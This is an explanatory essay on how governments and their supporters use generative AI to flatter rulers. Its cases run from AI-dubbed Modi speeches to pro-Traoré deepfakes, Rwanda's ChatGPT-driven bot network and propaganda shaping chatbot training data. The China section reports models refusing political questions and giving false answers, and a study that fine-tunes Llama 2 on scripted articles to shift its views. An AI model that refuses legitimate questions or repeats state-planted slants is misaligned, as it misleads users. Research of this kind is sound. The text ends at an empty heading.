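India's best-known use of AI to extend a leader's reach began with translation. In December 2023, Modi gave a speech in Hindi in Varanasi to visitors from Tamil Nadu, a southern state where few people speak Hindi. Bhashini, a government AI system, translated the speech into Tamil as he spoke, and Modi told the audience this from the stage. For the 2024 election, his party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), ran social media accounts that carried his speeches dubbed by AI into several regional languages.

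Live translation easily passes the earlier test for public information, because it lets a Tamil speaker learn what the prime minister said. A video dubbed into Tamil in his cloned voice carries the same information, but it also gives the impression that he speaks Tamil. That impression has some political value in a country where language is a sensitive subject and many southerners see the BJP as a northern, Hindi-speaking party. The dubbing is still a minor deception compared with a synthetic crowd scene from Cameroon.

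Campaigns have also used cloned voices to deliver messages the candidate never spoke. Daepp and colleagues found that Indian campaign teams commissioned holy-day greetings in the candidate's voice, though they don't single out the BJP. The candidate has approved the greeting and presumably does wish people a happy festival, but the recording falsely implies that he took the trouble to say it. The interviews also showed that teams adjusted videos to match viewers' caste and occupation. Combining a voice clone with a tailored script could let a prime minister appear to address potters and schoolteachers separately without speaking to either group.

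The people who make these copies have had to work out what is acceptable as they go. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs the AI company Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, told Daepp's team he stopped making deepfakes after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna became a national scandal and Modi said deepfakes should be banned. Jadoun thought his business was finished. Politicians were starting to seek him out, but he didn't want to take them on as clients. He and other technologists published a pledge to be open about their use of AI, and he decided to put a visible watermark on his work.

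Modi has condemned deepfakes while his party dubs his speeches with AI. The two are consistent if he objects only to portraying people without their permission. A rule against that would have protected Mandanna and still let politicians copy themselves. It would do little for listeners, though, who could mistake an approved copy for the speaker's real voice.

The soft fakes of Modi mostly come from influencers. The BJP also issues its own AI videos, and not all of them are flattering pictures of him. In September 2025 the party's branch in Assam, a state it governs, posted an AI video of what Assam would supposedly become without the BJP, with Muslims taking over public places. Petitioners brought it before the Supreme Court. Like a synthetic crowd, the video promotes the incumbent by inventing people, but it presents them as a threat he holds back instead of as his supporters.

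### Prabowo Subianto's cartoon

Prabowo Subianto ran for president of Indonesia in 2024 while serving as defence minister. He is a former general whom the army discharged in 1998 over the kidnapping of democracy activists, and he had already lost two presidential elections. His campaign used an image generator to present him as a chubby-cheeked, big-eyed cartoon that looked nothing like him. Supporters called the figure "gemoy", slang for cute, and it appeared on billboards, stickers and clothing, and across TikTok. He won in the first round with more than 58% of the vote.

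He wasn't yet the incumbent, so the avatar was strictly a challenger's. But he was in the cabinet, his running mate was the outgoing president's son, and the people then in power wanted him to win.

The cartoon could hardly deceive anyone about a fact, since no voter mistook it for a real image of Prabowo. It also contained no argument that an opponent could rebut. A drawing gives voters no answer, true or false, about what a candidate did in 1998, but it may make the question seem a bit out of place. It is hard to tell whether the avatar won votes, because Prabowo also had a member of a popular president's family on his ticket.

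That January, an official of Golkar, a party in the coalition backing him, posted an AI video in which Suharto, the dictator who ruled until 1998, urged people to vote. The official said openly that the video was AI-made, but Suharto, who died in 2008, could not have approved the words the party wrote for him.

### Venezuela's newsreaders

Venezuela's best-documented case involves invented newsreaders rather than a leader's likeness. In 2023 Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reported that state-backed news stations in Venezuela had been sharing videos of them. Gizmodo's *Generative AI Is the Newest Tool in the Dictator's Handbook* describes them as mostly white, English-speaking anchors who answered Western criticism of the country. They were made with self-service software from Synthesia, a company that sells talking avatars. Accounts promoting the Chinese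 government used similar figures for a fictional outlet called "Wolf News". Synthesia told Gizmodo that it had a moderation policy and technology to catch such misuse.

It is unclear who the Venezuelan videos were for. They were in English and argued with Western critics, which suggests a foreign audience, but state news stations, whose viewers are mostly Venezuelan, also shared them. If Venezuelans were the target, the videos may have used American-looking journalists because they seem to have no reason to defend the government, whereas viewers expect presenters on state television to do so.

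Freedom House's researchers regard AI news anchors as the next step after forcing or paying news stations to carry a government's message. Unlike a hired journalist, an avatar can't resign, leak the script or look unhappy while reading it. But it has no reputation to make the message credible, so it works only on viewers who don't know it is AI-generated.

Before AI newsreaders, propagandists used AI-generated faces for fake accounts. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) describes how these accounts took their profile pictures from a website, launched in 2019, that generates faces of people who don't exist. Attentive users learned to recognise the software's typical mistakes. These faces only appeared beside comments, whereas viewers are meant to listen to the newsreaders.

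### Which of them deceives, and about what?

Cameroon's video, India's dubbed speeches and Venezuela's anchors all put someone on screen who wasn't there. They mislead people about different things, so a label helps more in some cases than in others.

| What AI supplies | What a viewer may wrongly believe | What an "AI-generated" label would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the leader, with his consent | That he speaks the language, spoke to them personally, or is fit and at work | How he really is |
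| A cartoon of the leader | Nothing factual | Nothing much |
| An invented newsreader or citizen | That the person exists and has an independent opinion | Who wrote the words |
| An invented crowd | That many other people support him | How many really do |

Consent matters less here than in most arguments about deepfakes. It protects people from having words put in their mouths, but a ruler benefits from a deepfake he approves of himself, and the viewers are the ones who may need protection. A dubbed speech does them little harm. A livelier copy of a 92-year-old president is more serious, because voters have good reason to ask about his health. Critics in Cameroon already said that age had severely limited Biya's ability to govern. He had every right to approve the video, but it was still misleading about his health, which was what they most wanted to know about.

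AI copies of leaders also make real recordings less convincing. Gabon's former president Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018 and disappeared from view for weeks, and many people wrongly thought the video he then released was fake. Gizmodo reports that researchers believe this mistake may have helped set off an uprising against him. Showing a sick leader on camera used to be an easy way to prove he was alive, but each convincing avatar makes such footage slightly weaker proof.

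An invented citizen misleads people about where an opinion comes from. If the Venezuelan anchors had been captioned as AI-generated, viewers would have known that the faces were fake, but not whether the government was behind the words. For figures like these, naming the sponsor would be more useful than an AI label.

The invented crowd seems to me the most harmful of the lot, if it's believed, because it misrepresents the viewer's own neighbours. People can discount what a politician says about himself. They have a harder time discounting what thousands of others appear to think, and very few of them can check. Those who live near the square can say that it was empty, provided the picture names a square. A generic crowd in a montage like Biya's gives them nothing to contradict. (Anyone who knows how cheaply software makes such a picture should take little from it as evidence of support.)

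Unlike a paid crowd, a synthetic crowd has no people for reporters to interview. *Will 92-year-old Biya win Cameroon's presidency again?* (Eyong, 2025) reports that young people at Cameroonian rallies said they received money to attend. A hired crowd is misleading about why people came, but reporters can still count it and talk to it, which is how they learned about the payments. AFP could estimate a crowd of a few hundred people in Maroua for the same reason.

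A synthetic crowd can also be made of text. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment by Dash and colleagues (2025) on "AIPasta", a single message that AI has reworded many times so that it seems to come from many people. Participants were more likely to see a real consensus in the reworded posts than in identical copies of one post. A government could flood a comment section with such posts, and they would lack the odd hands and melted faces that give away the crowd in Biya's montage.

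Labels are also less useful when one video combines several of these uses. Biya's montage showed the real president looking more vigorous than usual, crowds that may or may not have existed, and idealised buildings. A "made with AI" label would have been accurate, but voters still couldn't have told which parts to disbelieve.

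## Who is behind AI praise of rulers: the state, hired proxies or fans?

Paul Biya's montage appeared on his own official account, so its source was clear. Much other AI praise of rulers comes from accounts with no visible link to a government. The best-known case is the many videos about Ibrahim Traoré, the army captain who seized power in Burkina Faso in September 2022, aged 34. He sent French troops home, moved closer to Russia and promised to defeat a jihadist insurgency, which has since killed thousands more people. Admirers compare him to Thomas Sankara, the revolutionary officer who led the country from 1983 until he was killed in 1987.

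### Songs, speeches and a tax-free country

Some of the videos show AI copies of famous singers performing hymns to Traoré. New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* describes one in which a fake R. Kelly sits at a piano and prays for "a soldier in a holy fight". The real R. Kelly is serving a 30-year prison sentence in the United States. Other videos show Beyoncé kneeling in tears and Selena Gomez sobbing in a bulletproof vest. Several channels set the same lyrics to different tunes. AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult* (2025) reports that one of the fake R. Kelly songs passed two million views within about two months.

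Other videos show Traoré giving speeches he never gave. In the most popular, he stands at a podium and asks why a continent so rich in minerals is poor. More than 26 million people watched and shared it, according to New Lines Magazine. Some believed it was real and others didn't care whether it was, including a viewer who wrote that if this was AI, "then let AI lead us".

Fact-checkers at Full Fact examined a similar speech, more than 25 minutes long, which had 626,000 likes on Facebook. *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025) matches the creases in Traoré's uniform to those in a photograph from a summit in Russia in July 2023, so somebody probably animated that picture. At one point in the video, his right ear appears twice. He also gives his age as 34, which was correct at the time of the coup but three years out of date when the video appeared.

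A third group of videos credits Traoré with achievements that never happened. *The social media accounts using AI videos to amplify pro-Traore propaganda* (Oluwafemi, 2025), from the Nigerian fact-checking service CableCheck, traces a claim that he had abolished all taxes to an AI newsreader on a TikTok account. Users shared the video more than 31,000 times. Burkina Faso's 2025 finance law introduced a new tax on people who sell online. Dubawa's *Inside the AI-driven propaganda elevating Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traore* lists many more false claims, including stories of a national line of aircraft and smartphones, a repaid national debt, and a cow that saved Traoré from a bomb by blocking the road.

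Some of this material is real footage with a false caption, an older trick that costs even less than generating a video. Clips of tower blocks that he had supposedly built showed a state housing scheme in Tizi Ouzou, Algeria, and a vast crowd said to be marching for him was at an anti-corruption protest in Belgrade.

### How many videos, and how many views

New Lines Magazine made the most careful attempt at a count. Its reporters searched YouTube for "Traoré" over several weeks and analysed 560 videos on five channels. Each channel's ten most viewed videos, 50 in all, had over 5.2 million views combined, or roughly 100,000 per video.

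Researchers identified 15 TikTok accounts that featured Traoré and 15 for each of the two rival commanders in Sudan's civil war: General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who leads the army, and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who leads the paramilitary force fighting it. The 100 most viewed videos had 144 million views. The top 25, which came from only ten accounts, had 95 million of those views.

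The 144 million views cover three men, and the magazine doesn't break the figure down, so it doesn't measure Traoré's audience alone. One of the three, Hemedti, is a challenger rather than an incumbent. The reporters found the accounts by searching, so the true total is presumably higher, but one enthusiast can supply dozens of views. The concentration is more informative than the total, because ten accounts drew about two-thirds of the views. Identifying the people who run those accounts would settle most of the argument about authorship, but nobody has done so yet.

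### Creators who earn from views

The simplest explanation is money. *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints*, an investigation by the Nigerian news site HumAngle, traced seven invented speeches to three YouTube channels, Pan-African Dreams, Black Rebellion and Univers Inspirant. The channels released all seven between 15 and 24 May 2025. Black Rebellion and Univers Inspirant had joined YouTube within nine days of each other that March, and both appeared to be in France. Traoré was the subject of 37 of Black Rebellion's 40 videos and 106 of Univers Inspirant's 112.

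Those six were in French and celebrated the achievements of France's past and present leaders. Whoever was behind them is therefore more likely to have been testing which leaders attract viewers than to have been an anti-French militant.

Advertisements ran during the videos, and HumAngle infers that the channels were probably earning money. That is likely but not certain, because YouTube can also run advertisements on channels that receive no share of the revenue. The evidence that a single team ran all three channels is weaker. It consists of the timing and an analysis by AI language models, which found similar wording. One similarity was a page description beginning "Welcome to", as many channels' descriptions do. HumAngle also acknowledges that creators can disguise their location.

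Full Fact's evidence supports the same conclusion. The earliest copy it could find of the speech it checked was uploaded to YouTube on 24 May. The description called the video "entirely fictional content created for entertainment purposes only", and the uploader had marked it as altered or synthetic. A covert campaign has little reason to label its work as fiction, but a creator who wants to keep a channel open has a reason to. People who see a copy on Facebook don't see the disclaimer, because the YouTube description isn't copied with the video.

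Several accounts that New Lines Magazine analysed also sold digital marketing courses on how to profit from viral AI videos. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* reports that two of the accounts that praised Sahel leaders in 2024 also promoted a marketing agency in Burkina Faso, and that a linked YouTube channel advertised a furniture cleaner. Lowy Institute's *How Burkina Faso's strongman became Indo-Pacific's unlikely hero* describes a fashion influencer and a comedy account that both switched abruptly to posting almost nothing but Traoré. The switch alone doesn't show whether they had noticed what was popular or somebody had paid them.

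### Pan-African supporters

Money explains why people make the videos but not why so many others watch them. Traoré was popular before the celebrity songs appeared. Dubawa reports that he drew probably the loudest ovation at the Ghanaian president's inauguration in January 2025, in front of at least 21 heads of state. On 30 April, tens of thousands of people rallied for him in Ouagadougou, the capital, and smaller groups did so in Accra, London and Montego Bay, according to Graphic Online's *Ibrahim Traoré*. (A junta can fill a square in its own capital, but it would struggle to fill one in Jamaica.)

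John Mutuma, a law student in Nairobi, told New Lines Magazine that he shares the clips and that they "speak to a truth I feel inside" even if they aren't real. Patti Boulaye, a British-Nigerian singer, shared one of the invented speeches on LinkedIn. Some commenters told her it was fake, and she posted another.

This is good evidence about who spreads the videos, but not about who makes them. The closest example in these accounts of a supporter who makes them is Paul Mucheke Wangechi, a Kenyan who runs the YouTube channel The Sahel Informer. He told New Lines Magazine that AI makes content cheaper, but that creators shouldn't use it to make things up. He calls himself a pan-Africanist and works as a digital marketer, so either explanation could fit him, and probably many other video makers too.

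### The junta's "digital army"

Burkina Faso has an organised group of online loyalists that calls itself the Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions, or BIR-C, after the army's rapid intervention battalions. A Burkinabe communications specialist, speaking anonymously for safety reasons, told AFP that some people were spreading the Traoré campaigns for money and others were working for the BIR-C. The specialist named the group's leader as Ibrahima Maiga, an activist who lives in the United States.

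Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, published an investigation of the group in July 2026. It concluded that Traoré created the BIR-C as soon as he took power, and that its members include activists, people close to the government, many anonymous accounts and a serving minister, according to allAfrica's *RSF accuse Ibrahim Traoré de posséder une «milice numérique»* (2026). The investigators reject the group's claim to be a spontaneous citizens' movement. They also allege that the defence minister, Célestin Simporé, ordered the fabrication of a false rumour, as PlaneteAfrique's *Désinformation au Burkina* (2026) reports.

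That is much stronger evidence than a pattern in upload dates, because it identifies an official and an order. But the order concerned a rumour, and the group's documented work is harassing journalists and spreading propaganda for the junta. Only AFP's anonymous source connects the BIR-C with campaigns that used AI videos, and that source didn't say the unit made the songs or speeches.

Some writers hold Ibrahim Traoré responsible for AI videos praising him without establishing who was behind them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Burkina Faso the World's Disinformation Lab Is an International Security Disaster* (2025) blames him for passing off the Algerian housing footage as his own work, but Oluwafemi found it on a Nigerian influencer's Facebook page and on a TikTok account. In *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré*, Olaigbe (2026) writes that Traoré has used deepfakes to bury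 his record. That may be true, but the people who traced individual videos traced them to influencers and anonymous channels, not to the presidency.

### Russian-linked networks

Confidence Isaiah-MacHarry, an analyst at the consulting firm SBM Intelligence, told Oluwafemi that the main immediate cause of the Traoré content was a "Russian troll factory" working in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Philip Obaji, a Nigerian journalist who investigates Russian influence, told AFP that media in Burkina Faso and Togo had taken money from agents linked to Russia to relay such campaigns. AFP's Burkinabe source ruled out direct links between Russia and the BIR-C, but thought Russia amplifies the BIR-C's message because it suits Moscow.

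In 2024, DFRLab, a team that investigates online manipulation, studied twelve TikTok accounts that praised Vladimir Putin and the Sahel's military rulers in French. Ten of them posted nearly identical material. At least eight seemed to use AI narration and scripts, and some put their own branding on footage from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which TikTok had banned. This looks like coordination, but two of the accounts promoted a marketing agency. Anyone can copy RT's clips, and a channel that relies on cheap material has good reason to do so.

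Neighbouring Mali has a similar mixture. AI videos portray Colonel Assimi Goïta, who took power there in 2021, as the saviour of the nation. allAfrica's *AI Deepfakes and Fake Fighters Reshape Mali's Information War* (2026) reports on a September 2026 study by the Timbuktu Institute in Dakar, which found that jihadists in Mali were making fairly basic AI propaganda and that separatist networks were inventing online characters. Russia's Africa Corps, the military force that replaced the Wagner mercenaries, was far more sophisticated. The institute's director, Bakary Sambe, called it "a genuine professional machine", as quoted in allAfrica's *Artificial Intelligence Reshapes Mali's Propaganda War* (2026). Russia has the means and the motive in the region, so it is a reasonable suspect for some of the praise of Goïta and Traoré, but this evidence doesn't link it to any particular song.

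### Videos from abroad, for viewers abroad

*Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*, from the Institute for Security Studies, notes that the countries producing the most posts that mythologise Traoré are often outside Burkina Faso. Dubawa located 23 videos on nine channels across Africa and the United States. In April 2025 the videos reached viewers in Vanuatu, Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands. That summer they reached Indonesia, where opposition accounts used an invented Traoré speech to make President Prabowo Subianto look weak.

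Most of the famous clips are in English, though Burkina Faso is a French-speaking country. An American researcher told AFP that the campaigns were meant to spread Traoré's personality cult to neighbouring English-speaking countries. If so, much of this material is propaganda aimed abroad, even if the junta paid for all of it. The French-language TikTok accounts are more likely to be domestic propaganda. One of them, FasoMediaTV, had over 100,000 followers and at least 140 videos with an AI label.

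One practical reason invented achievements do better abroad is that foreign viewers are less likely to know they are false. A shopkeeper in Ouagadougou knows whether she still pays tax, but a viewer in Nairobi doesn't know whether she does, and he may already be angry with his own government. An official who used the tax-free video to impress Burkinabe citizens would be taking quite a risk, while a creator in another country would not face that risk.

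### Rwanda's chatbot network

Researchers have much better evidence of coordination in Rwanda. President Paul Kagame won over 98% of the vote in 2017 and was due to stand again in July 2024. That May, news organisations led by Forbidden Stories published "Rwanda Classified", investigations that covered the suspicious death of a Rwandan journalist. A large number of posts on X attacked it.

*Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, Clemson University, 2024) traced the flood of pro-Kagame messages to a network of at least 464 accounts, which had produced more than 650,000 messages since January (Wack, *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages*, The Conversation, 2024). Like the sponsored campaigns in India, the network used ChatGPT to vary its wording. Some users forgot to delete their instructions to the chatbot and published those too.

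Wack explains in Hervada (2025) that the volume of posts made the rest identifiable, since "there aren't 1,000 ways of wording a single idea". The same 464 accounts wrote 44% of the posts with the *Rwanda Classified* investigation's hashtag in the days after its publication. They later promoted Kagame's election hashtags, although they posted most often about the war in eastern Congo.

Few people read the posts. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) reports that none of those it found got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. But Wack thinks the aim was to make the investigation hard to find, and OpenAI suspects that the operators also wanted their hashtags to trend, which a few did. OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts involved, but the network was still posting AI text in February 2025.

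OpenAI linked the activity to "individuals in Rwanda", not to the Rwandan state. Fans acting on their own are unlikely to have coordinated hundreds of accounts for months around the government's own priorities, so a proxy seems by far the most likely explanation, but no contract or payment has surfaced. Hired campaigns are familiar in the region. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes a suspicious network that boosted hashtags in favour of the Kenyan government's finance bill, in a country where campaigns commonly hire influencers to do this.

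### Hundreds of Trump supporters who don't exist

In April 2026 The New York Times reported on at least 304 TikTok accounts featuring AI-generated influencers who supported Donald Trump. The report, which Malaysia's The Star republished as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), describes a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball game. All three say the same line about making a friend, with the same clumsy caption. None of the accounts the reporters reviewed disclosed that they used AI. Some had more than 35,000 followers, some posts had over 500,000 views, and the comments suggested that many users took the avatars for real people.

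The accounts were connected, since they shared characters, wording and sound effects. One avatar changed appearance six times in 37 videos. Another spoke with a heavy foreign accent on 15 January and an American one the next day. The captions misspelled "president". These clues suggest that somebody outside the United States was involved and experimenting, though they don't show on whose behalf.

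TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded that they were spammers seeking engagement. The company can see data that outsiders can't, so its view deserves some weight, but a content farm hired by a political client would look a lot like a spammer. The Republican National Committee said it wasn't involved. The Times found no similar network on the left, which is consistent with either a hidden sponsor or spammers who had found that conservative viewers click more.

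Such a network no longer needs a rich sponsor. Zuhair Lakhani, whose company Doublespeed runs synthetic influencers for advertisers, estimated that each post costs one to three dollars to generate. At that price, either a teenager or a ministry could run one.

Trump reposted a video from at least one of these accounts, making it part of his own messaging. In the video, a platinum-blonde avatar made unfounded claims about California's governor. The people behind the accounts remained anonymous.

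### What a ruler gains from praise he didn't order

Rulers benefit most directly from other people's videos by reposting them. They get finished videos at no cost, choose the ones that suit them, and can say that somebody else made a video if it backfires.

A ruler who controls the press benefits without doing even that. In Burkina Faso the junta has expelled foreign media, and local outlets censor themselves because the army has sent some journalists to the front. Sharing posts about jihadist attacks counts as glorifying terrorism, which carries one to five years in prison. Serge Oulon, a newspaper director, has been missing since armed men took him from his home in June 2024. The government said it had conscripted him, but Reporters Without Borders found that the security forces had secretly detained him, according to Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso prominent journalist forcibly disappeared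 2 years on* (2026). ABC News' *Burkina Faso junta secretly detained journalist and others, advocacy group says* reports that former detainees described him and up to 40 others being held in a guarded house in the capital.

This also makes the fakes harder to disprove, including those the junta had nothing to do with. Bilal Tairou, an African fact-checker, told New Lines Magazine that his colleagues often can't reach the sources they need to disprove a claim, because so many outlets have closed or gone into exile. Online supporters then go after the critics who remain. Activists told The Africa Report that the state may not have to censor anyone, because these supporters silence critics first.

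The junta can correct the record when it wants to. On 1 March 2026 a fake state television bulletin claimed that Traoré was sending two battalions to defend Tehran, and the broadcaster quickly disowned it on Facebook. allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States* traces the clip to a network of false news accounts hostile to the Sahel's juntas. How quickly the broadcaster disowns flattering fakes would help show the government's attitude to them, but not whether it made them.

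Most of the pages in that hostile network appeared to be in Côte d'Ivoire, whose government is on bad terms with the juntas, but an expert on the region said there was "no way to attribute it with certainty". Similarly, the videos that praise Traoré help the junta, but that doesn't prove the junta made them.

Governments benefit from this material, but it is often wrong to say that they use it. Trump's repost is government use, and the Rwandan network probably is too. The Traoré songs and speeches are unattributed, and some were almost certainly made for advertising money by people with no ties to the Burkinabe government.

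## How do China, Russia and other closed states use it on their own citizens?

A government that controls the newspapers, the broadcasters and much of the internet doesn't need anonymous YouTube channels to praise its ruler. The clearest examples of AI videos that Chinese and Russian outlets have aimed at their own citizens are about foreign enemies, soldiers and supposed election fraud, not Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin. The leader benefits more from what chatbots say about him. China's government regulates chatbots' answers directly, and state media in many countries influence those answers by publishing large amounts of text online that AI companies train on.

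### China's eagle and cats

In spring 2026 China's state broadcaster, CCTV, released a five-minute AI animation about the war in Iran in the style of a classic martial arts film. According to Associated Press' *China state media turns to AI to tell its story* (2026), a white eagle in royal dress represents the United States, and its army attacks a group of Persian cats in black cloaks. The cats lose their leader, vow to fight on and close a vital trade route.

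CCTV's film went viral on Chinese social media, where viewers praised it for making a complicated war easy to follow. It reached English speakers only because an X user added subtitles, and that version drew more than a million views within days.

It is less clear whether two shorter AI clips from Xinhua, the state news agency, are aimed at Chinese citizens. In one, a bald eagle in military uniform sings about taking whatever he wants, a reference to Greenland. In the other, an eagle cages small birds for their own security. Shi Anbin of Tsinghua University describes this kind of video as a way to reach young people worldwide, and the party runs a "matrix" of accounts on X and Facebook, which China blocks at home. China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, is also testing an AI-generated "digital employee" called Yuanxi, which China Media Project, a research group, considers part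 of China's external propaganda.

The CCTV film barely counts as self-promotion, since it shows neither Xi nor the party and flatters them only by making their rival look cruel. A genre of clips from August 2025 comes closer. A Chinese soldier from the Second World War meets a modern one and is comforted to learn that China is now a superpower. Weibo Watch, a newsletter cited in Semafor's *Nationalist AI videos inundate Chinese social media* (2025), says the clips became part of the propaganda apparatus when state outlets reposted them. Trump also reposts his supporters' pictures, but the Chinese clips glorify the country rather than its leader.

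Xi is probably absent because drawing him as a cartoon would be risky for a state animator. Chinese censors have spent years removing jokes that compare him to Winnie the Pooh. State media can also reach a home audience without AI. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the Chinese military's account on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, got over six million likes for an analysis of American deployments based on satellite images.

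### The chatbot trained on Xi Jinping Thought

In May 2024 an institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a language model trained on Xi Jinping Thought, the president's official doctrine. The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* reports that the developers used seven databases, six mostly about information technology and one on Xi's doctrine.

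The public couldn't use the chatbot either. Zhuang's *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* describes a closed model still in internal testing, and ABC17 News' *China’s latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping’s political ideology* says it was mainly meant to demonstrate uses in cybersecurity and IT research. These reports date from the launch, so they don't cover what happened to it later. In 2024, at least, it was an office tool for a regulator, so citizens weren't its audience.

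### The rules for every Chinese chatbot

Ordinary Chinese chatbots matter far more, because citizens do use them. The government's interim measures of 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, explains how companies prove that they comply. Before launch, a company submits a test of 2,000 questions, and its model must either refuse or give an answer within the approved limits on at least 90% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which probably includes the names of top leaders. By November 2025, 611 services had registered.

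Since a refusal counts as a pass, refusing to answer is often the safest response. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models between 0% and 2.8%. Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

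The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu cite information about top leaders as an example, because the government publishes an official version that a chatbot can safely repeat. So a chatbot under these rules tends to refuse questions about a dissident but answer questions about the president. The study can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, though the Chinese model that refused least was the one released before they took effect.

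The official language also turns up in answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, in English and then in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party and a "community with a shared future for mankind", Xi's signature slogan. CEIAS counted how often official Chinese messaging displaced the answer on the ten most affected topics.

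| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

All four companies work under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain why Qwen behaves so differently from Kimi. The figures are also somewhat uncertain because another AI model scored the answers, each model got each question only once per language, and CEIAS reached the models through a reseller whose suppliers may add their own instructions.

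### How state media reach foreign chatbots

American chatbots don't have to follow Beijing's rules, but they still describe China's leaders more favorably in Chinese than in English. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data, the text a model learns from.

Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages that matched either newspaper articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

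The researchers then tested whether the scripted articles change a model's answers. They trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, further on the articles. When asked about China's government in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 articles gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The original called China an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 articles the model called it a democratic one.

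Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one asked in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked the Chinese-language answer no more often than chance would predict. Real users' questions about Xi or the party produced a similar pattern, though an AI model judged those answers.

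Models may favour China more in Chinese simply because Chinese people write more warmly about their country than foreigners do, with no help from the state. The Llama experiment is partial evidence against this, because the scripted articles shifted the model more than other state-controlled news on the same subjects, and more than a random sample of Chinese web text. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English. Switching to Portuguese moved them only about a seventh as far, so the shift isn't just models being more agreeable outside English.

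Most of the state's text reaches web datasets through unofficial websites. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state media websites in a different web dataset, which made up only 0.2% of the Chinese text. Waight's team matched wording instead of web addresses, and just 12% of their matches came from known government or news sites. Since 1.64% of the text matched, those sites also accounted for about 0.2%. The datasets differ, so the similarity is partly luck, but it suggests that filtering out official websites will miss most of what the party wrote.

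The evidence is less consistent on whether Chinese-made models also favour Xi more than foreign models do. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) found no significant favouritism towards leaders from a model's home country, and found that Qwen was not unduly positive about Chinese leaders. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Soviet leaders, but that comparison changed both the language and the maker. More recent work suggests that both matter. Dartmouth's *Student Research Examines Loyalties of Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek did, and that DeepSeek rated him highest in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, compared nine current models in 2026 and found DeepSeek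 V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both languages.

Chinese models matter most for Xi's standing at home, because China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. The slant in American chatbots mainly reaches Chinese speakers abroad.

### Turkmenistan, Belarus and North Korea

Foreign chatbots could matter more in countries too small to have a large AI industry. Li and colleagues found that state media supply 8.3% of the Turkmen text in their dataset and 7.8% of the Belarusian, compared with 1.0% of the Russian. These figures cover state media from every country, including the US-funded Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which publishes in Turkmen and Belarusian. Not all of the 7.8% therefore favors the Belarusian government.

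Waight's team also tested 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more favourably models described its government in the local language compared with English. When Messing repeated the test on newer models and 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was -0.89, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

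That method can't isolate North Korea, because it shares its language with the South. Several models give more favorable answers about the North Korean regime when asked in Chinese than in English. But few North Koreans can use the open internet, so this hardly affects how Kim Jong Un looks to his own people.

These measurements concern what chatbots learned from text, so they don't show whether the press offices in Ashgabat, Minsk or Pyongyang generate pictures of their leaders. A government could publish huge numbers of speeches online without using an image generator.

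### Russia's selfie and its invented victories

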